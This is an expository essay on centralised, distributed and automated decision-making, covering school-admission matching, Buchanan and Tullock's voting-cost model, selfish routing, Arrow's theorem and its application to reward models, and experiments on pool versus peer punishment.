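# Centralised and distributed decision-making, and the preference for automated central control

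## What makes a decision centralised, distributed or automated

In centralised decision-making, one person, body or system decides a question on behalf of many people. In distributed decision-making, many people or bodies each decide part of it and adjust to one another, as buyers and sellers do in a market. Every large society uses both. Software can now make some of these decisions. An automated decision system makes a decision, or in practice determines it, without a person judging each case. Whether people lean towards central control, and will lean further as the machines improve, is an open empirical question, and everyday vocabulary makes it hard to ask.

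A *decision right* is the recognised power to settle a given question, regardless of who supplies the information or does the calculations. *Delegation* is handing that right to another person, body or machine, whether or not the giver can take it back.

### School places, allocated three ways

A town with a few secondary schools, some more popular than others, can assign places in three ways. It can let families apply and schools choose among the applicants. It can have an official assign each child, usually to a school nearby. Or it can collect everyone's preferences and have software work out the assignment. New York City has used all three methods, and economists have compared them.

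In *The New York City High School Match*, Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth describe the admissions system of 2002–03, which they then helped to replace. Children ranked up to five of more than 500 programmes. Some programmes had to admit by lottery or favour children from the neighbourhood, while others judged applicants individually. Children received a letter with the schools' decisions and could accept one offer and one waiting-list place. Two more rounds of letters followed. Of almost 100,000 applicants, only about 50,000 got an offer in the first round, and about 17,000 of those got several. After the final round, about 30,000 children went to schools that were not on their lists, mostly because officials had placed them in their local one. The city was therefore already assigning children centrally when the rounds of offers failed to place them.

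Economists call the underlying problem congestion. Time runs out before schools can make enough offers and hear back. *Allocating Students to Schools* (Che, Grenet and He, 2025) illustrates this with two applicants and two schools that have one seat each. Both schools may offer their seat to the stronger applicant, who can take only one, so the other seat stays empty even though the second applicant wanted it.

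The city switched to a procedure called deferred acceptance for children entering high school in 2004. Software runs the procedure on ranked lists from families and schools. Che and colleagues give a small example with three pupils, here called Ada, Ben and Cleo, and three schools, North, South and West, with one place each. Ada wants South, then North, then West. Ben and Cleo both want North, then South, then West. North ranks Ada first, Cleo second and Ben third; South ranks Ben first, Ada second and Cleo third. First, Ada applies to South while Ben and Cleo apply to North, which provisionally keeps Cleo and rejects Ben. Ben then applies to South and displaces Ada. Ada applies to North and displaces Cleo. Cleo applies to South, which rejects her, and then goes to West. Every pupil now has a place, so the provisional places become final.

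Ada and Ben would each prefer the other's place, and swapping would not affect Cleo's place. But it would put Ben in a school that Cleo wanted and where she ranked above him. Another procedure, top trading cycles, makes that swap. Software can run either procedure in an instant, but computation can't determine which is right. Somebody has to decide whether pupils' wishes or schools' priorities should take precedence.

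In the first year of the New York match, about 3,000 children ended up at schools they had not chosen, a tenth as many as before. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues attribute much of the drop to giving each child a single offer and allowing lists of up to twelve schools instead of five. The city could have lengthened the lists without centralising anything, though that would have meant even more letters. At least 3,000 more children than before also got one of their first five choices, which is harder to attribute to the longer lists.

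Abdulkadiroğlu and co-authors returned to the comparison in 2017. According to Che and colleagues, their estimate scores all three methods on a scale where neighbourhood assignment is zero and the assignment that maximises pupils' total satisfaction is 100. The match scored about 80 and the exchange of letters at most 35. This is strong evidence that coordination got children into schools they wanted, though one of the match's designers helped produce it. The estimate does not measure how families felt about a computer placing them.

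### Information, calculation, decision right, reversal

When people complain that "the computer decides", they may mean any of four things: where the information is held, where the calculation happens, who has the right to decide, or who can reverse the result. These four need not involve the same place or person.

In *Computational foundations of the human world*, Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues (2026) distinguish centralised from distributed decisions by where the computing happens. They argue that the information needed for a collective decision is almost always spread across the population, but the computing can happen in a single office, across the whole population, or anywhere in between. (The economist Friedrich Hayek based a famous argument for markets on this spread of knowledge.) Their example of central computing is an election, in which each voter knows their own preference and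 a commission collects the ballots and counts them under a fixed rule.

The election commission does all the counting but has no say in who wins, because the decision right belongs to the electorate. That would still be true if a counting machine replaced the clerks. A court may be able to order a recount or void the result, a power that neither the voters nor the machine has. The electorate keeps the decision in practice only if other people can check the count. If nobody can, whoever runs the machine holds the decision, regardless of the law.

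Decisions can stay distributed even when a central computer system handles the paperwork, as in a school admissions system that Ireland is piloting. In ten areas, parents seeking a place for 2027/28 fill in one online form on a state website. According to gov.ie's *Apply to school pilot*, each school still sets its own criteria and their order of priority, issues its own offers and keeps its own waiting list, and the education department has no role in choosing the criteria. A child can receive several offers.

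Software engineers make a similar distinction. FEE's *What does decentralization really mean*, a reprint of an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, distinguishes the number of physical computers in a system from the number of people or organisations that control them. It treats the two as largely independent, since one company can own ten thousand machines on five continents. Automation and centralisation can also occur without each other. A single school could use software to rank its own applicants, while an official with index cards could place every child in town.

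Reversal gets the least attention of the four, though it changes who holds power over the final result. In New York, just over 5,100 pupils appealed against their match in the first year, and the city granted about 2,600 appeals case by case. In England, under the *School Admission Appeals Code* (2022), parents can take a refusal to an independent panel of at least three people, including someone with no background in running schools. The body that refused the child appoints the panel, or has a clerk do so, but may not appoint its own members or anyone whose connections cast doubt on their impartiality. The panel's decision is binding, according to the *School Admission Appeals Code consultation document*. The Department for Education's *Admission appeals in England* (2026) reports that parents won only 15.0% of the 7,600 primary appeals heard.

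### Degrees and levels

Most decisions consist of smaller questions, and different people can have the right to settle each one. In the Irish admissions pilot, a common timetable sets the dates, schools set the criteria, and parents choose among the offers they receive. If a child finds no place, two state agencies can designate one, according to the Department of Education and Youth's *Circular on Post Primary Admissions Process* (2026). The department also intends to test handling offers through the central system. That would centralise the process somewhat further, but schools would keep the decision right that matters most to parents as long as their own criteria determined the offers.

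Hamilton and colleagues place most organisations between the extremes. In an army, reports go up through layers of command and orders come down, and in a bureaucracy the lower levels keep some room to act on their own. Abbott, in *Complex Systems + Systems Engineering = Complex Systems Engineering*, argues that nobody builds large systems with all the control in one place, because the centre would become a bottleneck and lack the detailed knowledge to decide well. He adds that when an authority does try to control everything, many of the real decisions are still made elsewhere, because people learn to word their requests so that the rules produce what they want.

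Abbott argues this without measurements, but there are some from school admissions. Boston used to assign places centrally by a rule that filled first choices first, so a child who listed a popular school first and didn't get in could find their second choice already full. Che and colleagues quote a parents' group there that advised members to put an undersubscribed school they liked at the top of the list. When Chen and Sönmez tested the same rule in a laboratory in 2006, about 80% of participants misreported their preferences. Although the city's computer made every assignment, well-informed parents had a fair amount of control over the results.

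Whether an arrangement counts as centralised also depends on which levels are being compared. New York broke its school system into more than 30 community districts in 1969, began returning control to the city in the 1990s, and reorganised its education department in 2002. A district superintendent would see City Hall as the centre, while the state government in Albany would see it as local government. In England, the local authority decides admissions for community schools and is the centre to their head teachers, but Parliament sets its powers. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 will significantly reform local authorities' powers of direction, according to the law firm Ward Hadaway's *School admissions code briefing note*. A law that let councils overrule more schools would centralise admissions from the schools' point of view, but a minister could still describe it as giving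 power to local government. Calling a system "more centralised" is therefore unclear without naming the decision and the two levels being compared.

### What "people prefer central control" could mean

The sentence can express at least three claims, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others.

A preference for central control may mean that people say they want it. Showing this requires surveys of representative samples, with questions that name the decision, the proposed decider and a realistic alternative. Anecdotes mislead in either direction. Daily Maverick's *Western Cape Parents Face Admissions Anxiety As Department Blames 'Double-Parked' Offers* (2026) reports that when the South African province published its school placements for 2027, one mother said things had worked much better when parents could deal with schools directly. But a school on the next road had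 just turned her daughter down, so we can't tell whether she objected to the central portal or to the refusal, and she was only one parent. Stated wishes also change with experience. In a study by Narita, summarised by Che and colleagues, more than 70% of New York families who were unhappy with their match and reapplied reversed their original rankings, mostly because they had learned something since. Opinions about who should decide might be just as changeable, but school rankings alone are not enough to show that.

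The claim may instead be that people choose central control when they have the option. Testing this requires a real choice between arrangements, with the effort and the likely result as equal as the researcher can make them. Such choices are rare in ordinary life. In many American districts, a child goes to the neighbourhood school unless the family enters the central match. A family that does nothing may like having officials assign the place, or it may have missed the deadline. Some applicants in Chile turn down university places from the central platform for programmes outside it, but they may just want those programmes and have no view of the platform. Boston's lists are also imperfect evidence of preference, because what people submit depends partly on the rules.

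Institutions may instead drift towards central control without anyone choosing that result. Opinion data can't settle this historical claim, because a town whose residents all dislike central allocation could still end up with it through a series of steps that each seemed sensible. Testing the claim would require a dated record of who held which decision rights and why each transfer happened, over a period long enough to include moves away from the centre. A history of New York's schools that began in 1990 would show power moving steadily to the city, but would miss the earlier move away from it that a history beginning in the 1960s would include. Some gradual expansion is also deliberate, and so isn't drift. The Irish department, for example, describes its pilot as the first step towards a nationwide system.

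The spread of central systems is poor evidence for the first two claims. New York adopted its match because an official in the education department asked an economist for advice. Families may well have liked the result, but nobody had asked them to choose between the arrangements.

### Autonomy

A person's autonomy is their capacity and standing to direct their own life by their own judgement. Philosophers disagree about what that requires, but it helps to distinguish control over a single choice from a say in the rules that frame it. The New York school match gave families more control over where a child might go by letting them list twelve schools instead of five. City officials set that limit, however, and over 22,000 children used all twelve lines, which suggests that many would have listed more. If a town's residents instead voted to send every child to the nearest school, they would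 have a say in the rule but could choose a school only by moving house.

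## How the costs of collective choice can favour a single decider

If a town's residents vote on how to assign school places, getting enough of them to agree takes meetings, arguments and concessions. If only a few people decide, the others may get a rule that harms them. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock weighed the effort of reaching agreement against the risk of such harm. Under their model, even people with no liking for authority could have good reason to leave a decision to one person.

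### How many people should have to agree

*External cost* is the loss a person bears from decisions that others take without their consent. *Decision cost* is the time, effort and bargaining needed to reach a collective decision. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock imagine someone choosing a voting rule before knowing which issues will come up. The more people who must agree, the less often the group will act against this person's interests. If everyone must agree, the external cost is zero, because anyone can block a harmful decision. But the decision cost rises with each extra person who must agree. The best rule minimises the sum of the two costs.

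Buchanan and Tullock drew their curves without numbers, so the figures here are invented. Ten people share a decision, and *k* of them must agree. The external cost is (10 − *k*)², which falls to zero at unanimity. The decision cost is *c*·*k*², where *c* measures how hard it is to reach agreement. As *k* rises, the external cost falls at a rate of 2(10 − *k*) and the decision cost rises at a rate of 2*ck*. The total cost is lowest where these rates are equal, a condition Buchanan and Tullock give in *The Rule of Unanimity*. Solving for *k* gives k* = 10/(1 + *c*).

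| Difficulty of agreeing (c) | Best number (k*) | Total cost at k* | Total cost if one person is enough | Total cost if all ten must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | 20 | 81.25 | 25 |
| 1 | 5 | 50 | 82 | 100 |
| 9 | 1 | 90 | 90 | 900 |

When c is 9, letting one person act is best, even though it exposes everyone to an external cost of 81, because requiring a second person's agreement would raise bargaining costs by more than it reduced external costs. This result does not depend on anyone preferring to be governed. Buchanan and Tullock also see little reason to prefer requiring 51% of voters to requiring 49%, unless one of the cost curves bends sharply at the halfway point.

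The smooth curve for decision cost probably understates the cost near unanimity. If nine of ten people must agree, the others can replace someone who demands too much with the tenth person. If all ten must agree, each can hold out for most of the gain. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock illustrate this with a rule in some American towns that let objections from 20% of nearby property owners block an exception to the zoning plan. A stubborn owner had reason to accept a reasonable offer, because he might not find enough neighbours to join his protest.

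Delay is another disadvantage of collective choice. *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (2026) models a group whose votes arrive over time, with a fixed deadline. Acting early risks adopting something the majority would reject, while waiting brings in more votes but postpones any benefit. Digital voting makes this choice more common because the group can watch the count as votes arrive. Sometimes the group can then decide sooner without giving up any say in the outcome. For example, once six of ten members have voted for a proposal, a group that decides by majority has no reason to wait for the other four.

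### Other answers to a high decision cost

A group that finds it hard to agree can leave the matter to individuals instead of appointing a single decider. In the invented case with c = 9, the best collective rule costs each person 90. If the harm people do one another by acting alone comes to only 60, they should not decide collectively.

A group can also divide into smaller ones. Buchanan and Tullock compare a country of 100 voters with one of 1,000. A simple majority takes 51 people in the small country and 501 in the large one, so the small country can more easily require a larger share of its people to agree. Residents who can move to another district also have some protection from bad decisions, and less reason to spend months fighting over them. Spillovers limit how far dividing can help. A town's schooling, for example, affects people beyond its borders. Buchanan and Tullock would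 enlarge the deciding unit as long as spillovers from the places left outside do more harm than the extra bargaining needed to include them.

A group can also use different rules for different decisions. People may want near-unanimity before a council can take their land, but be happy for a clerk to choose the colour of the bins. Some people enjoy political argument, and Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge that they should give less weight to decision costs and choose rules that require wider agreement.

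The calculation depends on people not knowing which side of future disputes they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock say it has little relevance to a society split into lasting racial, religious or class blocs, one of which is dominant when the rules are written. Members of that bloc can expect to win most votes, so they have little reason to give others an equal say. Such a society may have a single ruler for reasons unrelated to the effort of reaching agreement.

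### Anyone may act, or the same person always acts

In the model, k = 1 means that *any* one person may act for the whole group, not that the *same* person always acts, so the bottom row of the table is not a case for dictatorship.

Buchanan and Tullock explain the difference with street repairs paid for by a property tax. Suppose ten residents share the tax equally and any of them can order a repair. A repair that costs $1,000 costs the person who orders it only $100. Someone who values a smoother street at $150 will order it, even if nobody else benefits and the group loses $850. Since all ten residents have the same incentive, the town spends far too much on its streets. The average taxpayer would pay less if a single roads commissioner had the exclusive power to order repairs.

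The formula's external cost of 81 for k = 1 is therefore wrong for a named decider. Buchanan and Tullock expect the real figure to be lower for the people governed, and zero for the person who governs. How much lower depends on who the decider is, which a formula based on k cannot take into account. An average can also hide how unevenly the costs fall. When anyone may act, residents take turns imposing costs on one another, whereas a commissioner might neglect the same street every year.

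Buchanan and Tullock call dictatorship the most efficient rule if only decision costs count. They add that a person who thinks a dictator might harm them will never rationally hand over important decisions. "Never" is too strong by their own method, which is to minimise the sum of decision costs and expected harm. A person could rationally accept some expected harm if agreement were difficult enough to reach.

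### What goes wrong when nobody coordinates

People can also impose costs on one another without making any collective decision. The economist Arthur Pigou gave the standard example in 1920. Drivers can take either of two roads between two towns. The long road always takes an hour. The short road takes *x* hours when a share *x* of the drivers use it, so it takes half an hour if half of them do and an hour if they all do.

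The short road is never slower than the long one, so self-interested drivers all take it and the average trip takes an hour. A central controller could assign a share x of drivers to the short road and the rest to the long one. The average trip would then take x² + (1 − x) hours, which is lowest when x is one half. Half the drivers would take an hour and half would take 30 minutes, for an average of 0.75 hours. The average trip without coordination is 4/3 as long.

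The drivers on the long road gain nothing from this, since their trip still takes an hour. They would save time by disobeying, because the short road now takes only about 30 minutes. The controller has to enforce the assignment or make it acceptable in another way, such as having drivers swap roads every other day so that everyone averages 45 minutes.

A toll produces the same split without assigning drivers to roads. Suppose all drivers value their time equally and the authority charges the equivalent of half an hour's time for the short road. When half the drivers use it, their trip takes half an hour, which together with the toll is equivalent to the hour the long road takes, so nobody wants to switch. Each driver still gives up the equivalent of one hour, and the whole gain goes to the authority as toll revenue, so drivers benefit only if it spends the money on them or gives it back.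 The authority sets the toll, and drivers still choose their own route. Buchanan and Tullock similarly treat charging people for the services they use as a substitute for requiring wider agreement. A resident who had to pay the full $1,000 for a street repair would not order one worth $150.

An authority can also change the roads. In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess described a network with two routes, each made up of a road that always takes an hour and a road that takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers using it. Drivers split evenly and every trip takes an hour and a half. If someone then builds an instant connection between the two roads that slow with traffic, all the drivers use both of them and every trip takes two hours. Closing the connection would save everyone half an hour and still let them choose between the two original routes. *Improving the Price of Anarchy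 for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* shows that an authority can reduce the worst-case ratio below 4/3 by slowing some roads, without knowing in advance how much traffic there will be.

Economists and computer scientists call the ratio between the worst uncoordinated outcome and the best possible one the *price of anarchy*. In *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved that the highest possible ratio on any road network is 4/3 if two conditions hold. Travel time on each road must be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to traffic, neither of them negative, and each driver must be a negligible part of the traffic. Under those conditions, a perfect controller could cut total travel time by at most a quarter.

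Without them the loss can be much larger. If the short road takes x⁴ hours, so that congestion builds up suddenly, the ratio in Pigou's example rises to about 2.15, and steeper curves can raise it without limit. If each driver counts as a whole unit of traffic, as a convoy might, the ratio is at most 5/2 for proportional delays, according to Sakos's lecture notes *Price of Anarchy* (2025).

All these ratios compare drivers with a controller who knows every delay, makes no mistakes and costs nothing to run. The price of anarchy is therefore an upper limit on what central assignment could gain. Roughgarden and Tardos begin by observing that regulating traffic may be expensive or impossible, and a real traffic authority with poor data could easily do worse than the drivers.

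### Arrow's theorem

Some people defend a single decider on the grounds that a group has no coherent will to carry out. They often cite a 1951 result by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which builds on a much older puzzle about voting.

Suppose three residents must choose whether their town builds a library, a park or a swimming pool. Ann ranks them library, park, pool. Bill ranks them park, pool, library. Carol ranks them pool, library, park. Ann and Carol prefer the library to the park, Ann and Bill prefer the park to the pool, and Bill and Carol prefer the pool to the library. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whatever the town builds, two of the three residents would have preferred the same alternative.

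If they vote on two options at a time, the order of the votes determines the result, so whoever sets the agenda can control the outcome without voting. If they first choose between the library and the park, and then between the winner and the pool, the pool wins. If they start with the park and the pool, the library wins.

Arrow asked whether some cleverer procedure could avoid this. He considered every possible way of turning people's rankings into one ranking for the group, and set five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) presents in their modern form:

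- **Unrestricted domain.** The procedure must work whatever rankings people happen to have.
- **Social ordering.** It must always produce a ranking from best to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone prefers the library to the park, the group's ranking must put the library above the park.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's ranking of the library and the park must depend only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of the pool.
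- **Non-dictatorship.** There must be no person whose strict preferences the group's ranking always follows.

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. Majority voting on pairs of options meets all of them except social ordering, as the example of the three residents shows.

### Why the theorem does not recommend a dictator

Arrow proved that the five conditions conflict, but not that non-dictatorship is the one to give up. A dictator satisfies the other four, which may be why people take the theorem as an argument for dictatorship, but a group that drops a different condition can keep everybody's vote. Arrow's framework also leaves out bargaining, delay and the harm a ruler might do, so it can't show that one decider would have fewer drawbacks overall than many.

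"Dictator" also means less here than it does in ordinary use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a committee of three that decides by majority. One member, Zelig, adopts the opinions of whoever sits nearest to him. He is always on the winning side, so he counts as a dictator, although he only follows other people. The example works because Zelig's habit limits which combinations of opinions can arise. If any combination can arise, a dictator is someone who gets their way even when everyone else disagrees, which is closer to the ordinary meaning.

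In practice, there are several ways around this problem. People often rank options along a common scale, so the procedure does not have to handle every possible combination of rankings. If the three residents were voting on a small, medium or large budget, each would probably have a favourite size and like the others less the further they were from it. With an odd number of such voters, majority voting never produces a cycle, and the middle voter's favourite wins. The encyclopedia also cites evidence that discussion sometimes moves preferences towards this pattern.

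A group can also drop independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Borda count does this by giving each option more points the higher each person ranks it. But voters can cheat by putting a strong rival to their favourite last. Borda is said to have answered this objection by saying that he meant his scheme for honest people.

People could instead grade each option as good, acceptable or poor, and the group could rank the options by their middle grade. Arrow's framework allowed only rankings, and late in life he accepted that grades opened up possibilities it had excluded. Grades help only if people mean roughly the same thing by "good". Measuring how strongly people feel would also help, but only if that strength could be compared between people.

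One of the worse ways out is to require the group's ranking to be consistent about strict preferences but let it be inconsistent about ties. If the other conditions stay, the result is an oligarchy, each of whose members can stop the whole group from preferring anything that member dislikes.

### Machines that combine preferences

A computer that collected everyone's rankings and worked out the best choice for all would still be combining many rankings into one. Arrow proved that no procedure for doing this can meet all five conditions, regardless of who or what carries it out or how much computing power is available.

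AI developers already face the problem when they train chatbots. They commonly show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They then fit a *reward model*, which gives every possible answer a score, and train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) points out that when the people disagree, fitting one set of scores means settling their disagreement. Mishra's *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem to this kind of training, along with a related theorem by Amartya Sen about individual rights.

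Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey how the standard method handles disagreement. With unlimited comparisons, and with each answer free to take any score, it ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would. It therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that adding a new answer can change how two existing answers rank against each other. Suppose 100 people compare two answers to a question about a sore knee, and 60 prefer "rest" to "exercise". If a reworded version of "exercise" is then added, and everyone ranks it just below the original, the count gives two points for first place and one for second. "Rest" gets 120 points and "exercise" gets 140, so "exercise" now wins even though nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

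Chatbots can produce any number of rewordings of an answer, so which answers people get to compare can affect the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others. It works, but someone has to define what counts as similar.

Real reward models have a further problem because they score all answers by their features, using the same weights. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that some common ways of fitting these weights can score one answer above another even when everyone prefers the other. This can happen because the weights that best fit all the comparisons together may rank that pair wrongly. The result violates weak Pareto, which every standard voting rule satisfies. The proof shows only that such cases exist, not that they are common, and annotators rarely all agree anyway.

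No set of scores can reproduce the residents' cycle of majority preferences. If the library scores higher than the park and the park higher than the pool, the library must also score higher than the pool, but a majority prefers the pool to the library. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that a reward model can represent a group's majority preferences only if they contain no cycle. This result is separate from Arrow's because it requires the scores to match the majority on every pair. One response is to drop the ranking and let the machine choose at random with suitable odds, which here would give each project a one-in-three chance.

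Some researchers hope to avoid voting puzzles by having an AI maximise a weighted sum of everyone's satisfaction. Supporters of this approach usually justify it with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024). But someone must set the weights, and calculating the sum requires knowing how strongly each person feels, which choices between pairs of answers do not reliably reveal. If 60 people prefer "rest" and 40 prefer "exercise", the record of their choices can be the same whether the 60 feel mildly and the 40 strongly, or the reverse.

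Preferences can still be combined. Conitzer and colleagues, in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), note that Arrow's theorem prompted a large body of work on relaxing his conditions, which leaves many usable methods. But these methods can give different results from the same preferences, as the two procedures for school places did. Somebody therefore still has to choose a method, and calling its result "what people want" hides that choice.

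### Automation can push either way

In Buchanan and Tullock's model, automation could weaken the case for a single decider by making agreement easier to reach. Software could collect opinions, summarise arguments or suggest compromises, and AI-assisted deliberation is already a research field. In the invented case, if c falls from 1 to 0.25, the best number of people who must agree rises from five to eight.

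Buchanan and Tullock concede that if the common good were easy to identify and everyone sought it, there would be little reason to put up with slow and costly democratic institutions. The case for a single decider would be stronger still if the decider were guaranteed to stay "benevolent". People who believe a machine has no relatives to favour and no career to advance may think it comes close to that guarantee, and so expect a lower external cost from it than from a human ruler.

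With the best voting rule, the total cost per person in the invented case is 100c/(1 + c). Suppose that a single decider involves no bargaining, so that its only cost is the external cost people expect. When c is 1, the best voting rule costs 50. Residents who expect an external cost of 60 from a human official will keep voting, but if they trust a machine enough to expect only 30, they will hand the decision to it. If software also reduces c to 0.25, however, voting costs only 20 and they should keep the decision. The model can't predict whether residents will keep voting, because that depends on how much software lowers c and how much they trust the machine.

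The case for a single decider also depends on the costs people expect. If the machine's decisions actually cost each resident 70, those who expected 30 have made a bad bargain, and they will need a way to notice this and take the decision back. Even a machine with no interests of its own has to decide whose wishes give way when people disagree. Ann, Bill and Carol could all be sure it meant them well, and two of them would still prefer a different project to the one it built.

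## Why groups hand enforcement to a central authority

Agreeing on a rule does not make people follow it. In Pigou's example of the two roads, drivers on the long road could save time by disobeying, so the controller needed a way to enforce the assignment. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought this need was the main reason to have a ruler. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that people with no common power above them live in a war of everyone against everyone. Even those who want peace can't rely on others to keep an agreement, so they have little reason to keep it themselves. He proposed that everyone agree to give a sovereign the power to punish.

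His argument suggests that people will fail to police one another and will choose a central enforcer if they can. Researchers have tested both predictions with small groups playing games for money, and neither holds in general.

### Free-riding on the pot and on the punishing

The usual test is the *public goods game*. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, put players in groups of five and let each decide in every round whether to pay €0.50 into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 3.1 and divided it equally among all five players, including any who had paid nothing. If all five paid, each gained €1.05. But each €0.50 returned only €0.31 to the player who paid it. A player who kept the money while the other four paid gained €1.24, and the four gained €0.74 each. Taking a share without paying, called *free-riding*,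 always earned a player €0.19 more than paying, but if everyone did it, nobody gained anything.

When players can do nothing about free-riders, contributions usually collapse. One remedy is *peer punishment*, in which players spend their own money to reduce a free-rider's earnings. It often stops the free-riding, but in short games the cost can exceed the gain. Some players also punish contributors, and anyone who is punished may retaliate. John Locke warned in 1689 that punishing offenders is dangerous when they resist.

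Peer punishment also creates a new way to free-ride. Everyone benefits when somebody punishes a free-rider, but only the punisher pays, so a player who contributes to the pot and leaves the punishing to others earns more than one who does both. Economists call this *second-order free-riding*. If players copy whoever earns most, punishers should gradually disappear and ordinary free-riders should return. *When Punishment Pays* describes this as replacing one puzzle about cooperation with another.

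*Central punishment* means that one authority or paid organisation punishes on the group's behalf. If members fund it in advance, it is called *pool punishment*. It costs money even when nobody misbehaves, just as a county has to pay its sheriff in a year without crime. But Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015) point out in *The evolution of sanctioning institutions* that anyone who hasn't paid for the sheriff is visible straight away, so the sheriff can fine that person as well as free-riders. When members punish free-riders themselves, nobody can tell who would punish and who wouldn't as long as everyone contributes to the shared project.

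### A choice between police and peers

Traulsen and colleagues offered eight groups both kinds of punishment in the same game. Before seeing the contributions, each player could pay €0.50 towards what the instructions called the police. Every free-rider then lost €1.00 for each player who had paid. After seeing the contributions, players could also punish directly, spending €0.50 per free-rider to take €1.00 from each. Anyone could sit out a round for a guaranteed €0.40. After two practice games, the groups played ten rounds in which only free-riders paid fines. In fifteen further rounds, players who contributed but did not support punishment paid the same fine as free-riders.

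In the first ten rounds, players made little use of either kind of punishment, though they used the police (pool punishment) slightly more. Once the wider fines began, support for the police rose and peer punishment almost vanished. On average, a majority of the group chose pool punishment in 87.5% of the last ten rounds. No more than two of the five players used peer punishment in any of those rounds.

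Free-riding became rarer, but players also earned less. The highest average payoff in the experiment was €0.79 a round. With the police and the wider fines, the average was about €0.51, not much more than a player got for sitting out. Even with perfect obedience, each player could have earned only €0.55, because all five would still have paid €0.50 for the police. According to Traulsen and colleagues, the groups would have done better to drop the police and return to peer punishment.

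Players kept paying for the police because refusing would have lost them money. If the other four players support the police, a player who contributes to the pot but refuses to pay for the police saves €0.50 and loses €4.00 in fines. Even if only one other player pays, the fine is €1.00, twice the saving. Players who wanted to abolish the police therefore could not safely be the first to stop paying. Traulsen and colleagues describe the players as trapping one another, so "prefer" in their title is too strong for these rounds. The ten rounds before the fines were widened are better evidence of what players wanted, and the police had only a small lead in them.

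The researchers' measure of support also favoured the police. Players had to fund the police before knowing whether anyone would free-ride, but could use peer punishment only when there was somebody to punish. If all the members of a group were ready to punish, and all contributed as a result, the group would have shown no peer punishment.

The sample was also small, with only eight groups. The researchers treated each group as a single observation because its members influence one another, so one group that behaved differently throughout would change the 87.5% figure by 12.5 percentage points. In six other groups that had only the police, majorities supported the police in 83% of the last ten rounds, but this was not significantly different from half.

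Zhang and colleagues divided 238 first-year students in Vienna into 18 groups and ran 50 rounds of a similar game. In each round, a player could join a game with police, one with peer punishment or one with no punishment, or not play. Players who didn't want to pay for the police could switch to a game where the police had no power.

At first, about 55% of the players chose peer punishment and only about a third chose the police. In the nine groups where the police also fined people who did not fund them, the share choosing the police rose to 63% by the last round, and six groups settled on that option. In the other nine groups, where people could be protected by the police without paying, the share fell to 19% and no group settled on the police. This is stronger evidence of choice than the Traulsen result, though players chose from experience, with 15 seconds between rounds, and mostly switched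 to whatever had just earned more. Punishers in the peer game earned less than players who paid for the police, so peer punishment gradually became less attractive.

The police in both experiments were better than any real force. They never fined the wrong person and never took bribes.

### When the enforcer can make mistakes

In *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016) studied a central authority who was a person and could make mistakes. They ran 30 separate populations, each with ten citizens and one randomly chosen authority. Every four rounds, citizens chose between a group where the authority could punish, a group where citizens could punish one another, and a group with no punishment. Each round, citizens had 20 units to keep or contribute, and the researchers multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them out within each group. Each punishment point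 cost one unit and took three from its target. In the authority's group, the citizens split the cost of punishment. The authority earned the average of what those citizens made before punishment, and so had a reason to encourage contributions.

Nicklisch and colleagues gave the authority no better information than the citizens and no stronger penalties, so the two punishing groups differed mainly in who decided on punishment. The researchers varied how well anyone could see what others had contributed. Depending on the population, the signals were right 100%, 90% or 50% of the time, and a wrong signal showed a different amount, chosen at random.

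If signals about contributions are 90% accurate and ten people all contribute everything, the chance that at least one of them appears to have held something back is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, in every round. Everyone else sees the same false signal, so where members punish each other, several may punish the same innocent person at once.

| Accuracy of signals | Most popular choice over the whole game | Average earnings with peer punishment | With a central authority | With no punishment |
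|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Peer punishment | 31.6 | 29.2 | 26.1 |
| 90% | Central authority, by a small margin | 28.8 | 27.9 | 25.5 |
| 50% | No punishment | 25.9 | 25.7 | 25.4 |

Groups with peer punishment earned the most on average at every level of signal accuracy, so earnings alone can't explain why the authority became more popular at 90%. Citizens tended to leave a punishing group after it punished people who had contributed at least the average. At 90% accuracy, somebody who contributed everything received an average of 0.48 punishment points a round from peers and 0.27 from the authority. With perfect signals, both figures were close to zero. The authorities punished about as much as was needed to deter free-riding, while citizens together punished more than that, even though they were spending their own money.

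Nicklisch and colleagues also compared individual authorities, classing one as good if it punished apparent high contributors less often than citizens in the peer group did. At 90% accuracy, only four of the ten authorities were good. These four clearly attracted more citizens in the final rounds than either alternative, while the other six attracted few. With perfect signals, peer punishment attracted more citizens than even good authorities did. Central punishment was therefore clearly the most popular option only when information was imperfect and the authority rarely punished cooperators. This finding needs replication, because only four authorities produced the result at 90% accuracy and the overall difference between good and bad authorities fell just short of statistical significance.

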